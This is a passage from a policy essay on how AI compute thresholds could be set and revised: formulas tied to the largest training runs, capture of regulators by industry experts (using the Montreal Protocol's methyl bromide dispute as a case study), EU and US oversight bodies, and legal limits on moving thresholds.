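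A formula can also be designed to need less information. In the earlier example, the line was a tenth of the median of the five largest runs. The secret run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would have moved that line only from 3 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25, so not knowing about the run causes a 1.3-fold error instead of a tenfold one. Using the median also limits what a company can gain by exaggerating. The formula stops working if three of the five leading developers hide their runs, so it can only supplement compulsory reports.

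### A public line from secret data

A regulator could collect confidential reports, apply the formula and publish only the resulting number. Developers would then know the threshold before they start training, but they would have to trust the regulator's sources and arithmetic. By contrast, anyone can recalculate the American merger thresholds from published GNP figures.

The published number may also reveal the size of the largest run. If the law sets the line at a tenth of the largest run and the regulator announces 5 × 10^26 FLOP, every competitor can work out that the largest run used 5 × 10^27. That would give developers another reason to under-report, since they care about keeping secrets from competitors. Anthropic, for example, described its redactions to METR's report as removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

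The regulator could hide some of this information by rounding the line down to 1 or 3 times a power of ten. It would then publish 3 × 10^26, and competitors would learn only that the largest run was between 3 × 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. But the line could be up to 3.3 times too low. A line based on the median would also reveal less. If it moved from 3 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25, competitors could infer that somebody had completed a large run, but not how large it was.

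A rule that imposes duties should not have a secret threshold. In *Heinrich* (2009), airport staff in Vienna had applied EU rules to a man with tennis rackets in his hand luggage, but the list of items banned from the cabin was in an unpublished annex. The EU's Court of Justice held that the annex could not bind individuals, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. A secret compute threshold would fail for the same reason. Officials could still use one to decide which companies to inspect first, much as tax authorities use secret criteria to choose whom to audit.

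Publishing the number meets the basic requirement, but a company just above the line also needs a way to contest the number. An independent auditor could repeat the calculation from the confidential reports, and a judge could examine them in a closed hearing. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove confidential facts from the published assessment, but METR kept the right to say that facts had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on them. A regulator could add a similar safeguard by stating how many developers had reported, how much of the calculation rested on estimates, and how far the line would move if those estimates were wrong by a factor of two.

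## Who advises the bodies that revise thresholds

A regulator that receives confidential reports from AI developers needs people who can judge whether the figures in them make sense, and many of those people work for the developers or used to. This creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. It also creates expertise dependence, in which a regulator cannot reach a judgement without the industry's people, data or tools.

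*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one", and officials can come to depend on companies' expertise even if everyone is honest. Suppose an official has to lower a line of 10^25 FLOP to offset two years of better training methods. One company supplies records showing that its efficiency doubled each year, so the official sets the line at 2.5 × 10^24. Another company's methods improved tenfold a year, which would put the line at 10^23, but it has published nothing. The official's line may therefore be 25 times too high, even though the first company told the truth and the official followed the evidence.

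Dependence can also lead to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in AI usually means large companies with a stake in the answer. Rules on gifts, shares and jobs can help prevent capture, but they don't give a regulator the data it lacks.

### Industry engineers and the end of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol has relied on industry experts for decades. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises the parties on which ozone-depleting chemicals users can replace, and at what cost. Under the terms of reference in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, the panel has 18 to 22 members, and each of its technical committees has about 20. About half should come from developing countries. Governments nominate the panel's members, and the parties appoint them for up to four years. Members must act as individuals and may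 not take instructions from anyone.

Members can work for affected companies, but they must declare their interests every year, including jobs, shares and patents, and report any important change within 30 days. A member with a conflict of interest may have to stay out of the relevant discussions or decisions. The rules do not cover strong opinions or past interests, such as a job that ended last year.

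Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, compares the panel's work on CFCs with its later work on methyl bromide, the pesticide at issue in *NRDC v. EPA*. The organisers of the first assessment, in 1989, excluded CFC producers because they expected them to obstruct it. Producers later joined the technical committees and did not obstruct the work, according to Edward Parson, whom Gareau quotes. Industry members often knew the chemicals best, and most scholars credit the committees with solving technical problems that stood in the way of substitutes.

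The large producers also had a commercial reason to help. They expected to sell HCFCs, which could bring up to ten times the returns on CFCs, and they could afford to switch more easily than small competitors.

Even so, the experts were sometimes too cautious. The committee on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, could not at first agree on a full phase-out and proposed a 60% cut. Industrialised countries ended halon production by about 1993, before substitutes were fully on the market. They could do this because users stopped releasing halons unnecessarily and managed existing stocks better.

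### The dispute over methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide to sterilise soil, especially for strawberries and tomatoes. Its producers had no substitute to sell. In 1994 the committee on methyl bromide had 65 members, including producers, and there were accusations of bad faith at its meetings. In 1995 most members thought production could fall by half by 2001, while one minority thought it could end by then and another thought it could fall by only a few per cent. The parties chose a 25% cut by 2001. In 1997 they raised the cut to 50% and set 2005 as the date for a full phase-out in developed countries.

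The rules for methyl bromide allowed exemptions on easier terms than those for CFCs. An exempt use of CFCs had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government had to find that a ban would cause "significant market disruption" and that the user had no feasible alternative. This shifted the debate over exemptions from the needs of society to the profits of particular growers.

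The committee reviews requests and the parties decide on them. Governments submitted over 140 requests for 2005. The table shows the amounts for developed countries in tonnes. The figures come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), except the final approval for 2025, which comes from UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

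| Year of use | Nominated, all | Approved, all | Nominated, United States | Approved, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 10,754 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 7,418 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,958 | 4,262 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 1,188 | 994 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 | 235 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

For 2005 the parties approved 86% of what governments had requested. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* puts the amount approved for the United States, including a later addition to the 8,942 tonnes approved in March 2004, at 37% of the American baseline, although the treaty had limited developed countries to 30% since 2003. Some of the 37% had to come from stocks, but the exemptions still interrupted a steady decline. American users then needed only 7,170 tonnes, a quarter less than the parties had approved, which suggests that the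 government had overstated the need.

Accounts differ on what the committee advised in 2003. Gareau writes that it found workable alternatives for all strawberry and tomato growing, and that the United States overrode this finding with studies of particular sites. The United States also relied on an economic study that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund. According to *Balancing Expertise* (2019), the committee declined to rule on governments' claims about alternatives, which led to deadlock at the parties' meeting that November. Both accounts could be true if the committee thought that alternatives worked in general but would not judge each country's fields.

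The American delegate warned the November meeting that refusing the exemptions "could shatter the fragile coalition" that supported such treaties at home. When the parties met again in March 2004, the committee recommended approving most of the requests. One of its members protested by setting out melons, herbs and dates outside the meeting room, all grown without methyl bromide.

Gareau concludes that industry experts sped up the phase-out when their companies could profit from substitutes and slowed it when they could not. Parson similarly reports that the leaders of the methyl bromide assessment met the obstruction they had once feared from CFC producers. Two cases can't prove this explanation, because the weaker exemption test and pressure from American farmers also contributed to the delay. But it fits both cases, and the panel drew a similar lesson, recommending a smaller methyl bromide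 committee and a check on whether members represented companies that sold alternatives.

A treaty that caps training compute would put the largest AI developers in much the same position as the methyl bromide producers, since it would restrict their main product. Companies that sell security, model testing or narrower AI systems could gain from the cap, so a technical body that wants industry experts should recruit some from these companies.

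### The EU's scientific panel and AI Office

Members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest and pays them for tasks that its AI Office requests. It lists 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. It chose them through an open call, with attention to expertise, gender and nationality. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths to come from the EU or three associated countries, with no more than three from any one member state or associated country.

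The ban covers only current ties, so the panel can still draw on people who know how AI laboratories work. Miles Brundage, for example, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Companies give their views through a separate Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts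 to strengthen AI Office*.

The panel can issue an alert only if a majority of all its members, at least 31, vote for it. If 15 members don't take part, more than two-thirds of the rest have to agree. A member who wants information from a developer needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse to pass on the request. The panel therefore depends on the AI Office for much of the evidence it would need for an alert. It can advise on how to classify models, but it has no vote on the compute threshold.

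It can at least meet quickly. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on AI systems that help build better ones.

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for that unit and the one responsible for compliance together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. That would make 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

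The Commission has filled some of the gap with outside experts. Its Joint Research Centre recruited them from around the world to write six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues on compute thresholds. This makes the Commission less dependent on companies, but it still needs enough experts of its own to recognise a bad study.

### The American and British institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test advanced models but do not set legal thresholds. A government that tied a threshold to test results would probably ask such a body to do the testing.

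Congress made up to $10 million available for the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 budget year. The British government gave its institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023. An opinion article in European Business Review puts the British institute's staff at over 150, more than the whole AI Office had in June 2026.

Both bodies have relied on voluntary access. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. A company that dislikes the results can end such an arrangement, so testers have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Until August 2026, Anthropic could also choose whether to offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, but the Commission can now demand access to models.

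People move between these bodies and the laboratories. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU's AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Such moves are normal in a small field and are not evidence of misconduct, but officials who may later want a job at a laboratory have a reason not to offend it.

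### What researchers have found about industry influence

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. They mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues reach the political agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews show where experts expect influence, but can't measure how much it changes a law.

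In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for information capture, in which companies gain an advantage by flooding regulators with technical material. They used AI models to extract and help classify the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that information capture happens through public comments alone.

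The finding is reassuring about written comments but less so about influence in general. The study did not cover reports attached to comments, private meetings, or data that companies share in confidence. It also measured what people sent to regulators, not what regulators did with it. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final American rules, though a rule that matches a company's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

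### How influence could move a threshold

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and four companies, A, B, C and D, have trained models using 3 × 10^26, 8 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively.

| Proposed line | Companies covered | Who benefits from the change | An argument they could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | A, B, C and D | A, B and C, because D now has the same duties | Better methods make smaller models more dangerous |
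| 3 × 10^25 | A and B | C | Smaller developers find the duties harder to meet |
| 10^26 | A | B and C | A small regulator should concentrate on the frontier |
| 5 × 10^26 | None | A, B and C | Experience has shown that existing models are safe enough |

Independent experts have made the first three arguments too, so an adviser can't dismiss a proposal just because a company profits from it. It is better to judge the proposal by whether others can confirm the company's evidence.

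Companies can also influence the choice of metric. A company whose gains come mostly from post-training, for example, has reason to favour a limit on pretraining loss. Companies also hold most of the data on efficiency, so they can share the experiments that suit them and call the rest confidential. Requests for more evidence often sound reasonable, and sometimes are, but the delay helps any company that a tighter rule would restrict. If efficiency triples every year, then after two more years of study, developers at the old limit can get results that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start.

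*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* doubts that technology companies would push for rules to keep out competitors, since they have seldom done so in recent decades. It expects pressure from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Those groups might want a very low threshold to slow AI down, so they could still influence a body protected only against AI developers.

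### Which safeguards would help

Disclosure is easy and lets outsiders look for bias, but it doesn't remove it. The Montreal Protocol's rules let a member withhold confidential business information but exclude that member from related discussions. An AI body should adopt the same rule, because many of its best candidates will have signed secrecy agreements. It should also make members sell shares in AI developers, including shares they kept after leaving a job.

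A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a company and a regulator. If they have to wait before joining the regulator, their knowledge goes out of date. A wait after they leave the regulator does less damage and addresses the more worrying incentive, which is the hope of a future job at a company. It would still put off some recruits, so the government should pay people during the wait.

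Public money and computing power are the main ways to make regulators less dependent on outside expertise. At the prices assumed earlier for California's bill, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, so a regulator could compare old and new training methods in 20 runs for about $2.8 million. But repeating a run the size of Grok 4's would cost around $700 million, and some efficiency gains seem to appear only in large runs. Regulators therefore also need a legal right to see developers' records.

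Published reasons let other experts find mistakes, even if the regulator must withhold some data. Minority reports protect against false agreement. If a body reported only what everyone accepted, its most reluctant member would set the limit. The Montreal Protocol's committees work by consensus but must include minority views, and in 1995 delegates could see from the split on methyl bromide how uncertain the forecast was.

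Separating advice from decisions makes clearer who is responsible for what. The Montreal Protocol's panel may not recommend policy, and it must forward its committees' reports without changing their substance. Experts advising on an AI threshold could report how many models each possible line would cover, what those models can do and how confident they are in these findings. Officials would then choose the line. The separation is never complete, since judging whether a substitute for an ozone-depleting substance is economically feasible depends partly on how much cost seems acceptable. It is weaker still in the EU, where the AI Office helps to run the secretariat of the EU's own panel. Politis reports that Alessandro Abate, who is on the Commission's list of panel members, has become chief scientific adviser.

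### When governments ignore good advice

Governments may find it easier to ignore advisers who are more independent. In a 2024 decision, the parties to the Montreal Protocol acknowledged that the methyl bromide committee's reports were independent and robust, but said only that parties "should strive to respect" the results. The Commission has likewise not acted on Erben and colleagues' advice to raise its threshold.

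Governments sometimes have good reasons to depart from expert advice, such as costs that the experts did not consider. A law can require them to give those reasons. For example, if a panel recommended a new AI threshold, the law could give the responsible minister 60 days to adopt it or publish an explanation. This would prevent the government from rejecting advice by staying silent, though it would not guarantee a good decision.

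Giving exemptions an expiry date also limits the damage. The United States wanted its methyl bromide exemption to last three years, but the parties granted it for one, according to PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides. Governments then had to justify their requests every year. The process was slow, and approvals for developed countries from 2005 to 2024 add up to about 60,000 tonnes. But the approved annual total never rose, the United States received its last exemption for 2016, and Canada promised not to request one for 2026. If a government sets an AI threshold against its experts' advice, that threshold could likewise expire after a year unless the government justifies it again.

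## What a moving line costs in predictability

An expiry date forces a government to justify its threshold but leaves developers unsure what that threshold will be next year. A company commits tens of millions of dollars to a large training run months before it has a model to release, so it needs to know early which duties it will have. The table compares how much warning the main rules and proposals give.

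| Rule | Who or what moves the line | How often | Notice | Direction | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No set interval | Normally at least three months | Either | A higher number would presumably end the presumption for models below it |
| EU AI Act, definition | Developers, by releasing better models | Any time | None | Up | Can fall behind and lose their status |
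| California, New York | Legislature | No set interval | Depends on the bill; in California, usually until the next January | Either | Depends on the bill |
| South Korea | President and cabinet | No set interval | Normally at least 40 days for comment on a draft | Either | Depends on the decree's other conditions |
| US merger notification | Formula based on GNP | Yearly | About a month | Usually up | Not applicable |
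| Kumar and Manning's index | Formula based on the largest run | Every three months | Almost none | Up | Can keep their duties |
| US control on model weights | Anyone who publishes a better open model | Any time | None | Up | Closed models below the new line become free to export |
| SCALE Act (chips) | Commerce secretary, within a formula | At least yearly | None specified | Usually up, but can drop to zero | Not applicable |
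| MIRI's draft treaty | Technical body, subject to two vetoes | Any time | None specified | Probably down | Stay legal, but unfinished runs have no protection |
| Montreal Protocol | Meeting of the parties | After assessments at least every four years | About 14 months from proposal to effect | Mostly stricter | Not applicable |
| Human-expert line | Nobody, unless the baseline changes | Rarely | Developers learn their position by testing | Roughly still | Stay above it |

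Rules give the most notice of a change when many governments have to agree to it, and the least when a competitor's product moves the line. None of the AI rules guarantees nine months' notice, though a developer could plausibly take that long to go from deciding on a training run to releasing the model.

### Fair notice and retroactive punishment

Under American constitutional law, people must be able to find out what a law forbids before they break it. Lawyers call this fair notice, and a court can strike down a law that is too vague to provide it. The closest precedent for a line that depends on other companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. Contractors could be fined or imprisoned for three to six months for each day they underpaid.

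Officials told a company building a bridge that the current rate of wages was $3.60 and that it was paying some labourers only $3.20, but their own survey had found local wages from $3.00 to $4.05. The Court struck down the provision because "current rate" could mean the lowest wage, the highest or anything in between, and because nobody could tell where the "locality" ended.

The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has a similar weakness, because the most advanced models have different strengths and any of them could be the standard. An American court might well strike down a law with the same wording if it carried prison sentences.

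The US Constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbid punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time. If a government lowers a limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, it cannot prosecute a company for a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP that it has already finished. But releasing the model is a new act, and the government may be able to forbid that. The company may then lose its investment, even though its managers cannot be imprisoned for the run.

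Agencies face a similar restriction when they reinterpret a rule. The U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied a new indecency standard to programmes that had aired before it announced the standard, and fined 45 television stations $27,500 each for showing about seven seconds of nudity. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the FCC's orders for lack of fair notice but left the agency free to change its policy for the future.

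EU law has a broader principle of legal certainty. In a case on student grants, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that rules must be "clear, precise and predictable in their effects", especially where they may harm people or companies. The principle leaves some room for the law to develop. *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law* (Diaz Abad, 2023) quotes the Court's view that judges may clarify criminal liability case by case, provided the result was reasonably foreseeable when the person acted.

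Sudden changes can violate legal certainty even when nobody faces punishment. In *Test Claimants in the Franked Investment Income Group Litigation* (2013), the same court ruled against a British law that had, without notice, retroactively shortened the time for reclaiming tax. The government could shorten the period, but it had to give claimants reasonable time to adjust.

### How much freedom a lawmaker can delegate

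Developers can predict a delegated line more easily if the law restricts the body that sets it. European and American courts both require some restriction, though the European test is stricter for bodies outside the main institutions.

The European rule comes from a dispute over scrap metal, which Patrin (2021) describes in *Analysis of the Meroni cases (9/56 and 10/56)*. In the 1950s the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme to control scrap prices. The bodies calculated what each steelmaker owed, and two Italian companies named Meroni challenged their bills. In 1958 the Court annulled the payment orders. It held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that judges can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make economic policy.

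The Court applied this test more generously in *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The EU had empowered its financial markets agency to restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they don't own, hoping the price will fall. The United Kingdom objected that this gave the agency too much political discretion. The Court upheld the power because the agency could use it only against cross-border threats that national authorities had failed to deal with. The agency also had to consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months.

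European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) stresses that the ruling also allows the EU to give binding powers to specialised agencies, not only to the Commission. The EU could therefore let an expert agency set the AI Act's compute threshold. If the law required the agency to set the threshold so that it covered the 20 largest models, the arrangement would probably pass the Meroni test, because a judge could check the result. Letting the agency set the threshold wherever safety required would be much riskier.

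American law requires less. The U.S. Supreme Court case *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned the share of revenue that telephone companies pay into a fund for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. The FCC recalculates this share every quarter and set it at 25.2% for early 2022. Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount but had not set a numerical cap or rate.

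The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. It read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, because collecting much more than the programmes need would also break the law. Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and boundaries, but it doesn't have to give a number. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a law allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would contain a number and still leave the agency with boundless power. A law that let an agency set a compute threshold anywhere between 10^20 and 10^30 FLOP, with no other guidance, would have the same defect.

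Two other parts of the ruling support moving lines. The Court accepted that Congress could define the subsidised services as an "evolving level" because technology changes. It also accepted that a private company could prepare the forecasts used to set the quarterly number, because the FCC makes the final decision. An outside panel could likewise calculate a compute threshold if an agency made the final decision.

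The Supreme Court has struck down only two laws for excessive delegation, both in 1935, so delegation doctrine won't give American developers much certainty. The doctrine requires an intelligible principle, which makes an agency's goal clear, but a developer planning a training run needs to know the exact threshold.

### Why a reporting line can move more than a ban

A developer that wrongly expects to stay below a threshold has to write an unplanned report if the threshold triggers reporting, but loses the training run if it triggers a ban. A run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $83 million at the prices assumed earlier for California's bill.

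A cautious developer near an uncertain reporting line can simply report, but near an uncertain ban it has to leave a margin. If a company thinks the limit could fall threefold before it finishes training, it may plan for only a third of the compute the law allows, and the ban then prevents runs it was meant to permit.

American courts make a similar distinction. They require criminal laws to be more precise than civil and economic ones, and they allow less precision in laws that punish only people who acted knowingly (Rice, *Reforming Variable Vagueness*). A compute ban could therefore be held to a lower standard of precision if it punished only developers who knew they were above the line. But courts are not a dependable safeguard against vague rules, since McCarl (2014) found that they routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulations, even those with criminal penalties.

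The law may also limit who can move a line. The US Constitution lets agencies define crimes, but many countries reserve that power for the legislature, according to *A Political Interpretation of Vagueness Doctrine* (2019). In those countries, an agency might lawfully move a threshold for reporting but not one that people can be imprisoned for crossing.

### One developer, four kinds of line

Suppose a company decides in June 2027 to train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and release it in March 2028. In June the line is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the largest known training run, but the law applies the line in force on the release date.

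Nine months is not especially long. Erben and colleagues put typical training runs at two to six months, and Epoch AI notes that models are often announced weeks or months after training ends. Epoch AI also found, from 38 models, that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found that past runs fit most of the limits this theory predicts, but not its account of how developers choose a run's length.

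| Line | What the company knows in June 2027 | What could change by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by statute | The duties will apply | Only a new law would lift them |
| Annual index, reset each January to follow the trend in large runs | The duties will probably not apply, since the line needs to rise only 1.2-fold | The trend could stall |
| Delegated, with a three-month objection period | The present line and its purpose | The regulator could raise the line above the model, with at least three months' warning |
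| A tenth of the largest known run | Today's line | Any competitor could lift the duties by announcing a run above 6 × 10^26 FLOP |

With the index, the company doesn't need to forecast the exact number. If the trend grows four- to sixfold a year, the January line will be between 2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well above its model. A company planning a run of 2.5 × 10^26 would be much less sure whether its model would fall below the line.

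The line tied to the largest run is the hardest to plan around. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would take about six weeks to grow by the necessary 20%. But the largest known run hardly grew between early 2025 and late 2026. So the company's duties could end in July or still apply on the release date, depending on what its competitors build and when they announce it.

In these cases, the company at worst prepares for duties that no longer apply. A falling line is more harmful. If the line had started at 10^26 and a regulator had lowered it to 5 × 10^25 in December, the company would have had three months to meet duties it had not expected. It would already have been too late to meet some of them, such as protecting the model against theft during training.

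### Can a rule guide anyone if competitors set it?

The objection to frontier-relative lines is that people should be able to know what a law requires of them, and nobody can follow a rule whose content depends on what their rivals will do next year. Careful legal advice doesn't help, because the relevant facts don't exist yet. The Court struck down Oklahoma's law even though contractors there could ask their neighbours what they paid.

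A single published number partly answers the Court's complaint, which was about a phrase with several possible values. Congress provided for such a number in *An Act To amend the Act approved March 3, 1931* (1935), which covers federal building contracts. The labour secretary determines the prevailing local wage, and the government puts it in the advertised specifications. The figure still depends on what other employers pay, but contractors see it before they bid. A regulator could likewise calculate a compute line from competitors' runs and publish it before a developer commits its money.

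Defenders of moving lines also reply that fixed numbers are less predictable than they look. Their effect drifts and then lawmakers replace them abruptly, as happened with American limits on computer exports in the 1990s. The AI Diffusion Framework lost its force through a press release. Bertuzzi describes the EU's ageing threshold as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability.

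An outdated rule can stop applying. In *Gebroeders van Es Douane Agenten BV v Inspecteur der Invoerrechten en Accijnzen* (1996), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Dutch customs had charged about 1.2 million guilders on maize residues from Argentina under a regulation from 1974. The EU had since changed its customs codes and ordered the Commission to update the old regulations, but the Commission had missed this one. The Court held that customs could not apply the 1974 regulation because traders could no longer work out what it covered.

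The AI Act also uses "shall" for the Commission's duty to update the compute threshold. A provider could try the same argument but would probably lose, because 10^25 FLOP is as clear now as in 2023.

That difference also limits the reply. A company with a nine-month project can rely on a fixed number unless a change is already under way, even if the number no longer serves its purpose. The reply is more convincing for a company planning data centres over five years, because a formula can be easier to plan around than a fixed number that lawmakers may change at an unknown time and by an unknown amount.

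### Making the movement easier to plan for

With fixed review dates, developers know when the line might move, but not where. If there is one review a year and no further notice, a nine-month project has a 75% chance of spanning a review. With two a year, it always spans at least one. Publishing non-binding forecasts, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would help, though a company that relied on a wrong forecast would have no claim.

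A minimum notice period gives companies certainty. If every change took effect nine months after publication, the company in the example would have known its line in June. But the delay would leave lines out of date. At fivefold growth a year, a line meant to follow the largest runs would be 3.3 times too low by the time it applied. For a falling line, nine months of threefold yearly efficiency gains would let developers get 2.3 times as much from the old limit, and tenfold gains would let them get 5.6 times as much. Companies could also rush to start runs before a stricter limit took effect. Notice is mainly needed for tightening, so a regulator could let most relaxations apply at once.

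Limiting how far the line can move each year mostly helps companies far from it. Suppose the line is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the regulator may raise or lower it by at most a factor of three a year. Next year's line will be between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 knows it will have duties, and one planning 10^25 knows it won't, but one planning 6 × 10^25 still can't tell. The limit also holds back necessary changes. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the line can rise only threefold, the line will have fallen behind by a factor of 4.6 after three years.

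Protecting training runs that have already begun is probably the best trade-off for rules that require reports or audits. The law would apply the line in force when the main training run started, so a company that began training in September would face three months of uncertainty instead of nine. To stop companies from "starting" a run and extending it for years, the developer should register its planned compute and end date, and the protection should cover only that plan.

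Protecting a training run from a lowered limit is harder to justify when the rule bans models that could cause a catastrophe, because the protected run might produce such a model. A government could instead stop the run and compensate the developer. Paying $83 million for an abandoned run would be cheap if the danger was real, and the cost would discourage officials from lowering the limit on weak evidence.

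Advance rulings are useful where a rule describes the models it covers in words and a number cannot settle whether it applies. A developer would submit its plans and receive a binding answer, much as companies ask tax authorities about a planned transaction. American exporters could already ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify a model. The ruling would hold only while the facts matched the plan, and it should settle the model's classification without promising that the developer may release whatever model results from training. A small regulator could not answer every company, so it might offer rulings only for training runs within a factor of three of the line and set itself a 30-day deadline.
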